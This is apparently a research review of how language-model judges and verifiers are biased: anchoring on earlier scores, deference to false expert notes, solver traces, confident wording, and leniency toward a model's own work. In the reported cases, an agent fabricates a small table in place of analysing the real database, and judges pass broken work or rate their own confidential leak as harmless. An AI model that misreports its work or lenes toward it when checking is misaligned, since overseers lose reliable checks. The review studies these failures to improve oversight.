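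The researchers also tested giving verifiers a correct fact. They asked whether a marked structure lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. With no added fact, 48% of attempts produced a correct verdict. Giving the structure's true position on the axis in question raised this to 57%, while giving its position on the other axis did not help. Even with a fact that settled the question, these small models often reached the wrong verdict, which suggests that much of the problem is inability.

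Jin and colleagues ran 6,000 questions through a five-turn loop in which the model received the verifier's verdict and explanation and then tried again. With ordinary verification, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Between 67% and 96% of the answers that started out wrong, depending on the question set, were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% of these initially wrong answers ended up right.

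The new procedure prevented the decline but corrected almost nothing overall, with final accuracy at 41.3%. Among questions initially answered wrong, the share on which the verifier approved a wrong answer at least once fell from 88% to 43%. MedGemma was an exception, with more such approvals on three of the five question sets. The loop's design may have caused some of the original decline, because the feedback prompt asked for a "corrected answer" even when the verifier had judged the previous answer correct.

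### Plausible and implausible wrong answers

If seeing any proposed answer biases a verifier toward accepting it, the verifier should be somewhat lenient even toward absurd answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B check a range of wrong answers to 1,929 quiz questions. GPT-4o wrote three *foils*, or deliberately wrong answers, for each question. The hard foil was plausible and close in meaning to the right answer, the easy foil was on topic but clearly wrong, and the third came from an unrelated subject. Gemma also checked its own answers to the same questions.

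In the paper, a right answer counts as the signal, so a negative c means a bias toward "yes". The table reverses the sign so that higher values mean more leniency.

| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own answer | 59% | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | 0.14 |

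The bias toward saying "yes" was stronger when the wrong answer was more plausible and almost vanished when it was unrelated, so merely proposing an answer is evidently not enough to get it accepted.

Gemma's results are nearly what a model with one fixed standard would produce, so the change in the criterion does not mean that Gemma relaxed its standard for plausible answers. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers, and that midpoint moved too. Measured from the average right answer instead, the cut-off is c + d′/2, which is about 2.0 standard deviations for Gemma's own answers, 2.1 for hard foils and 1.9 for easy ones. It is higher for unrelated foils, at 2.7, but that estimate is unreliable because so few of Gemma's verdicts on them were wrong.

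The gap between Gemma's own errors and the hard foils is also difficult to interpret. Its own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the foils cover every question, including the many it can answer. When it changed a foil to another answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. A wrong answer is easier to reject when the model can produce the right one, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for its own answers.

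The experiment also suggests that anchoring can occur even when the checker writes no reasoning in which to search for support instead of errors. Gemma had to reply with a single letter, yet it accepted 68% of its own wrong answers in the main experiment. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to verify it, and the classifier predicted the verdict almost perfectly. Much of the judgement had apparently formed as soon as the model read the answer, so reasoning written afterwards may partly justify a verdict that was already likely.

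The leniency did not extend to every kind of task. Gemma also judged whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its verdicts hardly varied except on the "neither" pairs, so the researchers analysed only those. Gemma accepted 34% of its wrong labels and only 55% of its right ones. Sensitivity was low, at 0.53, but the criterion was −0.15, a slight lean toward rejection. These judgements were difficult for Gemma, yet it did not lean toward acceptance, so difficulty alone cannot explain over-acceptance.

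### Earlier scores as anchors

An earlier score can bias a judge even when the work itself is unchanged. This matters when a system stores past scores and includes them in the next evaluation prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Each judge scored them under three conditions:

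- The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The anchored prompt added an attempt number and an earlier score as well. The researchers drew the score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

Of the study's 192,000 calls to the judges, 185,271 returned usable scores. The table compares the anchored prompt with the baseline. Cohen's d is the difference in means divided by the typical spread of the scores, so it can be large even when the scores change only slightly, if the judge's scores rarely vary.

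| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | Change in share passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4 |

Scores fell for all eight judges, although the change for Llama 3.1 8B could be chance. They fell least for code reviews, by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Anchoring made judges stricter here because all the earlier scores were failing. It can therefore push verdicts in either direction, so an anchored judge isn't necessarily too lenient.

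On a creative-writing task chosen because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown an earlier score, but an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to learning that the text had failed before than the pull toward a particular number seen in human anchoring. On a summarization task, however, GPT-4.1 did give higher scores when the earlier score was higher. The anchored prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score. The judges had no way to know that the earlier scores were random, so giving them some weight was not obviously a mistake.

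The researchers also tested 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without the classifier's label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a false label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the false one, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one.

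Instructions meant to fix the problem gave mixed results. On the summarization task, asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop in score from 0.43 to 0.63. Anchoring may work partly through the reasoning that a model writes, which would explain why more reasoning made it worse, but this is a single task. A warning to disregard earlier scores left the drop at 0.46. On the marketing messages with false labels, the same warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy, though seven correct verdicts still switched to the false label. Leaving an irrelevant score out of the prompt is therefore safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

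## How confident claims and accounts of checking change a verdict

Kapetanovic and colleagues added earlier scores to their prompts as bare numbers. A checking model often receives something more persuasive, such as a reviewer's note that the work has failed or the solver's account of how it checked its answer. Two experiments from 2026 varied only such claims, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a false note from an expert led judges to abandon correct verdicts. In the other, a solver's false claim to have verified its answer did not lead verifiers to accept wrong answers, and it made several of them reject more correct answers.

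### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested four judges, each on about 980 records of agents' work from five datasets. Three of the datasets, from a collection called AJ-Bench, covered agents reorganizing files, changing a Postgres database and researching questions on the web. The other two contained command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified). The judges were instructed to investigate with their tools before giving a verdict. Automatic checks supplied the true outcomes.

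The note was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. It always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had confidently found either that all the requirements were met or that some were not. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each judge then reversed.

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
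| Database tasks | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File tasks | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command-line tasks | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software repairs | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 40%", matches the average for Opus 4.7. Some individual results are higher but come from small samples, such as Qwen3's 77% (36 of 47 items).

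A much weaker note suggests how many of these reversals would have happened by chance. Its unnamed writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought the judge's verdict might be wrong. After seeing that note, the judge reversed 11% of its correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% after the expert's note. Since even the weak note's writer questioned the verdict, chance probably explains no more than about 11 of those 31 points, which leaves at least 20 for the expert's confident claim.

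Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76%. If false notes appeared wherever its verdict was correct, its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6 would fall only from 75% to 67%. Assuming Opus makes errors equally often on good and bad work, its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two, would drop from about 1.4 to slightly below zero.

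That drop could occur even if Opus could still recognize failed work. The good work carried notes claiming failure, which make a judge stricter, and the bad work carried notes claiming success, which make it more lenient. Together, these opposite shifts in the criterion would look like a loss of sensitivity. If every item carried the same note, the effect would appear mainly in the criterion, c.

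The judges also reversed wrong verdicts, and at a higher rate than correct ones. Across all items, Opus reversed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its correct ones, while Sonnet reversed 33% and 11%. The evidence therefore still had some influence, although the judges may simply have been less sure of their wrong verdicts.

### What makes a note effective

To compare different notes, Brown and colleagues gave the judge, Sonnet 4.6, records of failed attempts and had it mark each of seven or nine possible errors, depending on the dataset, as present or absent. The notes concerned all the errors on the list. The researchers measured the share of errors not marked present without a note that the judge marked present with one. If it marked two of seven errors present without a note and four with one, the note had added two of a possible five, or 40%.

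| What varied | Version of the note | Unmarked errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Framing | States that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
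| Position | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the record | 66% |
| | Inside the record, as one of the agent's turns | 43% |

Sonnet responded most to a definite statement of fact from a human expert. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A claim from an earlier model judge moved the verdicts least, even less than a claim with no source. The wording of that note differed slightly from the others, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

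These results cover only one judge. They show that its verdicts shifted, but not whether the shift was a mistake, because there was no answer key for the errors in each record. Every attempt had failed, so some of the added marks were probably right.

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success: 61% versus 34% on the database tasks, 50% versus 18% on the file tasks, 53% versus 14% on web research, and 28% versus 5% on the command-line tasks. On software repairs, notes claiming failure overturned fewer, 21% versus 36%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges may have seen this well-known dataset during training. They also point out that the agents' records contained passing tests, which are hard to explain away.

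The usual pattern may arise because a judge has to find every requirement met to pass the work, but needs only one doubtful requirement to fail it. A judge looking for support for the note will therefore find it more easily when the note says the work fails.

### How judges reversed correct verdicts

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to compare each reversal with the same judge's run without the note. The panel sorted the reversals into three types.

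In *over-trust*, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then marked the work as failed because the expert had reported a failure.

In *hallucination*, the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One task called for three different, non-empty macros (recorded sequences of editing commands). The judge confirmed that the agent had written them but marked the work down because two were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

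In *under-investigation*, the judge stops checking too early. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made up a table of 12. When the judge saw no note, it counted the rows in the real tables and found the problem. When it saw a note claiming success, it looked only at the agent's table and rated the work 95% complete.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open models had a more even mix of the three types. (Brown and colleagues sometimes call the Opus judge Opus 4.6, but they list Opus 4.7 in their experiments.)

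Three people independently classified 97 of the reversals in verdicts about whether the agent had completed its task. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel agreed with the human majority on 74% of cases, but it attributed 26 cases to hallucination, while the people attributed only 9. Over-trust therefore does seem to be the most common type, but the panel's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

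Over-trust is strong evidence of deference because it rules out inability as the cause. More investigation did not obviously help. The two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open models did so less often. The judges chose how long to investigate, so difficult cases may have caused both the extra steps and the reversals.

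### Protecting a judge from false notes

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to a stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

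The warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the judge is right without help. Suppose the judge is right on 750 of 1,000 items, which is about Sonnet's rate, and every note contradicts its verdict. Without the warning, the notes would make 135 correct verdicts wrong and correct 75 wrong ones, a net loss of 60 correct verdicts. With the warning, they would make about 38 correct verdicts wrong and correct 30 wrong ones, a net loss of about 8. If the notes came from a reviewer who was usually right, the warning could do more harm than good.

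Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one case, a website blocked a page that a judge needed to check an agent's claim that a film was on a director's list of favourites. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when a note said the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list. In the other corrections, the judges either reinterpreted the same evidence or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

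The warning may protect less well against other kinds of influence, because the researchers wrote it knowing what the judge would face.

### A solver's account of its own checks

Chen and colleagues studied the *trace*, the account of steps, reasoning or checks that accompanies a candidate answer. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. One task asked for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The verifier saw four restaurants, short review excerpts and a recommendation that either met every requirement or broke exactly one. One excerpt always exposed any error, such as a complaint about an $80 meal for two at a restaurant recommended as cheap.

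The recommendation came with one of four traces:

- no trace
- a four-step summary
- a detailed account that went through each requirement in turn
- the detailed account plus a claim to have re-examined the requirement that the wrong recommendation broke

In half the trials, each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five verifiers judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable verdicts. Their instructions described them as independent quality-control reviewers and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

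At every level of trace detail, the verifiers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, and in 98% of those rejections they named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. But three verifiers rejected correct recommendations much more often as the traces became more detailed. The table compares their false rejection rates with no trace and with the most detailed trace.

| Verifier | No labels, no trace | No labels, fullest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, fullest trace |
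|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the false rejection rates of the other two verifiers also rose, from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, but these increases were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the false rejections were reasonable because, without labels, praise for the food could refer to any of the four restaurants. About 60% of the verifiers' explanations for the false rejections mentioned this problem. That explanation disappeared when labels were added. About half of the remaining false rejections came from treating a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. A trace that goes through the requirements one by one may encourage a verifier to demand proof of each.

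The conclusion that traces change strictness (c) but hardly affect the ability to tell errors from correct work (d′) rests on the combined results of all five verifiers. Without labels, c fell from −0.94 with no trace to −1.58 with the fullest one, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The evidence on strictness is sound, because false rejections rose from 39% to 60% while the share of errors caught did not fall. The evidence on ability is weaker, because the verifiers caught almost every error with or without a trace. By a rough calculation, they caught 281 of 285 with no trace and all 285 with the fullest one. If they had still missed four with the fullest trace, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. The errors were too easy to catch for these results to show whether a trace makes an error harder to notice.

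It is also unclear which feature of the traces caused the rejections. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the claims of verification rather than to length, partly because the longest trace was not the one verifiers rejected most. But that trace also contained the boldest claim of verification, and false rejections had already levelled off before it. Testing a trace of the same length with no claim of verification would separate the two explanations.

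Labeling the evidence is the easiest remedy, and it lowered the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would not help with Qwen3-Next, the most affected verifier, because its reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it was wrong.

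Developers could also remove or shorten the trace before the verifier sees it. For 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them wrong, Chen and colleagues' rates imply that a detailed trace prevents seven false acceptances and causes 105 false rejections. A detailed trace is therefore worth including only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

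### Why the two results differ

The choice of models does not explain the difference, because both experiments included Opus 4.7. On average, it deferred to the expert more than any other judge did, but it was among the verifiers least affected by traces. A model's resistance to one kind of claim is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

The source of the claim is a more likely explanation. The expert in the note had no apparent stake in the outcome. The trace came from the assistant under review, and the instructions had described that assistant as sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues' comparisons support this explanation. Their note had about half as much effect when it came from an earlier model judge instead of an expert, or when it appeared among the agent's turns instead of in the system prompt.

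Access to decisive evidence does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Chen and colleagues always showed the verifier the review that exposed the error, but many of Brown and colleagues' judges had also found decisive evidence before they reversed their verdicts. How clear the evidence is may matter more. One complaint about an expensive meal settles whether a restaurant is cheap, whereas an agent's work may have to meet many requirements that leave room for interpretation. Clear evidence still does not protect every judge. On software repairs, where tests can settle most questions, Opus reversed 37% of its correct verdicts, while Sonnet reversed 3%.

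Both experiments found it easier to push a checking model toward rejection than toward acceptance, which fits the idea that one doubtful requirement is enough to fail a piece of work. The results still differ on false claims of success, which got some failed work accepted when they came from an expert and almost none when they came from the solver.

A direct test would attribute the same claim, on the same tasks, sometimes to the solver and sometimes to an expert. Placing the note among the agent's turns comes close to this, but the verdict was still attributed to an expert in the text.

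### Confident and hedged answers

Neither experiment shows whether a checking model accepts more wrong answers when another model states them confidently. Brown and colleagues changed what a third party claimed about the work. Chen and colleagues changed the account of checking, but they wrote the traces from templates and used errors that the verifiers could easily see. Other researchers have changed the wording of the answer itself. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls it *scoring bias* when two inputs that differ only in surface features such as wording get systematically different scores.

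*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a candidate answer, with or without phrases such as "I'm not sure". For answers written by GPT-4, hedging cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o accepted from 93% to 74%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted from 18% to 11%. By a rough calculation, the criterion fell from 0.3 to −0.3 and d′ from 2.4 to 1.8, so the judge became stricter and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge could compare each candidate with the correct answer, so it had no need to treat hedging as a warning.

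Phrases expressing certainty did not have the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 91% of right answers with them, slightly fewer than without them, and about the same share of wrong ones. Contrary to the general pattern, GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Human judges were about 87% accurate whichever wording they saw, although that comparison used only 100 answers.

Newer models also penalize hedging. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, producing a more confident and a more hedged version of each. Six models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the hedged version higher, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 21% of the papers,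 Sonnet would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged one, and the reverse was true for 3%. GPT-5.5's verdict changed less often, with corresponding figures of 6% and 1%.

Most of the difference again seems to come from hedging. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and scored lower with all six reviewers. The confident versions scored clearly higher than the originals with only two. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three reviewers tested. Removing words such as "clearly" had a smaller effect and was statistically significant only for Sonnet.

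The researchers designed the rewrites to preserve each paper's content, but a hedge can weaken a claim as well as its tone. Saying that a method "seeks to preserve" meaning is a weaker claim than saying that it preserves meaning, so some of the lower scores may have been fair. Also, the reviewers were assessing each paper's overall quality, which is different from deciding whether an answer is correct.

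*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests correctness more directly. Three AI judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 500 factual questions. They chose the right answer 92% to 99% of the time, even though it was hedged and the wrong one was assertive. In another 500 pairs from the same source, the right answer was plainly worded and the wrong one cited invented studies and institutions. On these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was correct 79% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 71%, and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is no better than guessing.

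Yin and colleagues did not test the pairs in neutral wording, so the effect of each change on its own is unknown. The gap between the two sets still suggests that invented authority misleads judges much more than a confident tone does. That fits the effect of the expert's note, although a made-up study is also false evidence, which these judges could not check.

A warning about false authority raised accuracy to between 75% and 91%. Having the judge review its own decision for bias helped less. Of the 106 pairs that Opus had judged wrongly, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. As with over-trust, the judge could notice the problem and still give the wrong verdict. In a typical failed review, Opus recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in its decision.

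The effect of a confident tone also depends on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and compared three procedures. The assertive answer became at most 2 percentage points more likely to be chosen under the most resistant procedure, and 8 to 14 points more likely under the least resistant.

All of these experiments used fixed text, but a solver that can reply to objections may be more persuasive. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies exchanges in which a verifier questions a solver before deciding whether to accept its answer. In one failure it describes, the verifier raises objections and then accepts any confident-sounding reply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds tests in which the solver is told to defend a wrong answer. These tests come closer to the missing experiment because the solver can adapt its argument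 to the verifier's doubts.

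## Why models judge their own answers leniently

In many systems, the same model produces an answer and checks it, as when a coding agent reviews a change it has just written. Researchers often call the resulting leniency self-preference, but the term covers three things that need different experiments.

First, a model may favour text it has written even when nothing identifies the author. An experimenter can isolate this effect by hiding who wrote each answer and comparing how the model rates its own answer with how it rates an equally good or wrong one from another model.

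Second, a model may favour text that it is told it wrote. If the same text gets a different verdict when only the attribution changes, neither style nor quality can explain the difference.

Third, a model may accept an error because it would make the same error again. Researchers can test this by showing it another model's answer with the same error. If it accepts that answer as readily as its own, its leniency doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

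### Recognizing one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model being tested and one by another model or a person. They asked which summary was better and, separately, which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their average rates of preferring their own added up to more than 100%, which could not happen if both responded only to the same difference in quality.

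To test whether recognizing their own work causes models to prefer it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a narrow task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models identified their own work more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own work rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognize it.

Two checks addressed other explanations. Models trained on unrelated properties, such as a summary's length or its number of vowels, fell on the same line. Judges also did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models', so the training had not simply made the summaries better.

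The researchers acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. The two questions had the same form, so a model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote may have kept picking it when asked which was better. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. Their preferences showed no clear change on the other set, and Llama 2's showed no clear change on either.

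### When a model's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. News summaries have no answer key to check this against, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written each answer.

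Much of the preference was justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, chose its own, it was right 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on knowledge questions and 85% in programming. Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges.

The results look worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of these cases in mathematics, 73% on knowledge questions and 63% in programming. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 33%, 30% and 44%. The stronger model made fewer mistakes but preferred its wrong answers more often. The 86% calls for some caution because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Against five of them the figure was 100%, but there were few questions that Qwen2.5-72B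 got wrong and they got right. Against GPT-4o it was 53%.

Having the judge reason before giving its verdict helped. In mathematics, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71% to 56% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and was 35% for a version trained to reason at length.

A judge might find the same wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it, so these rates don't show that the judges favoured their own text.

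### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to choose its own wrong answer over a right one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again:

excess = s(own wrong answer, right answer) − s(other model's wrong answer, right answer)

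Here s is the probability that the judge chooses the first answer in the brackets. A judge that is merely confused by a question should have an excess near zero. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Mathematics: own wrong answer chosen | Excess (points) | Knowledge: own wrong answer chosen | Excess (points) | Programming: own wrong answer chosen | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
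| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | −2 | 54% | +3 | 50% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | −5 | 36% | 0 | 30% | +1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43% | +1 | 43% | +1 | 41% | +8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | −4 | 65% | +23 | 39% | +9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | +20 | 62% | +19 | 26% | +10 |

On average, the comparison removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average understates how much self-preference remains for strong models, because it includes judges that chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers, and each of these counts as a reduction of more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the original preference remained, although its mathematics result comes from only 20 questions.

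Some of the remainder could still come from repeated errors, because a judge is more likely to believe its own mistake than a different one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers from other models that reached the same wrong result as the judge. The findings were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Some strong judges apparently prefer their own version of a mistake to another model's version.

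The same method removed the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues had found in news summaries. With GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This removes much of the evidence that these models favoured their own summaries before fine-tuning, but it doesn't affect the fine-tuning result. Under the new comparison, reasoning also no longer helped consistently, and for some Qwen models the excess self-preference grew.

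Repeated errors may matter more on some tasks. For example, on Jin and colleagues' medical images, models favoured their own errors but also mostly repeated them when they answered from scratch.

### The same answer, ranked by different judges

The models in these comparisons are now old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven models.

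Models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt barely changed the average, which was then 1.26. The difference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.5 to 0.6 positions.

Claude Opus 5's results show why simple win rates mislead. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges usually ranked that answer near the top as well. Its measured bias was 0.97 positions, almost the maximum possible, because the other judges already placed its answers about second on average and it could raise them only to first.

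This method holds the answer fixed, but the judges may still disagree about what makes an answer good. GPT-5.6 Sol may rate highly the kind of detail it tends to include, or it may repeat the medical error that led to its answer. The doctors' review was incomplete, so it is not yet clear whether the model that wrote the answer or the outside judges came closer to a clinician's ranking. The result shows that models favour their own answers when names are hidden, but not whether they do so because they prefer their own text or because they repeat their errors.

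### Being told who wrote the work

When Ansari and colleagues showed the authors' names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Showing names is a weak test of attribution, however, because a name matters only if the judge recognizes it as its own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used the plainer labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed writing style as a factor by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

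The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to name the right model half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, but mostly because of differences in quality and strictness. After the researchers adjusted for both and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied, the judges' overall preference for their own sets was close to zero.

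For sets that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, the label "your own selection" led to scores 0.43 points higher than the label "another language model" did. It made no difference who had actually made the selection. Most judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

In a second test, on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label evidently doesn't make a judge more generous on every measure. Neither test had an answer key, so neither shows whether such a label leads a verifier to accept wrong answers.

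### Judging work in the same conversation

A coding agent may need no label to tell it who wrote a piece of work. Chat models receive a conversation divided into the user's turns and their own, so an agent that reviews its code in the same conversation finds that code in one of its own turns. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this position alone changes a rating. They compared three formats:

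- The baseline showed the work in a new conversation, inside the user's message.
- In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in the model's earlier turn and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

The study covered ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the main test of correctness, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them on a ten-point scale. The software's own tests determined whether the fixes worked. To test ratings of harmfulness, the researchers added code comments that encouraged insecure programming, kept the fixes that followed them, and asked the models to rate the security risk. Other tests covered agents that operate computers or handle confidential email.

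The clearest result comes from GPT-5's ratings of its own repairs. With ties counted as half, a randomly chosen working repair received a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format. Under the bell-curve model, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.3 in a new conversation to 2.0 and 1.7 in the other two formats, because GPT-5's ratings of broken code rose more than its ratings of working code.

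Repeated errors can't explain the change, because GPT-5 identified nearly all of the broken repairs when it saw them in a new conversation. The format can't fully explain it either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in the same two formats, as if it had written them itself, the figure stayed at 99%. The bias was strongest when the work appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it. Khullar and colleagues take this to mean that the model somehow recognizes its own work.

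Ratings of harm shifted too. In an email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

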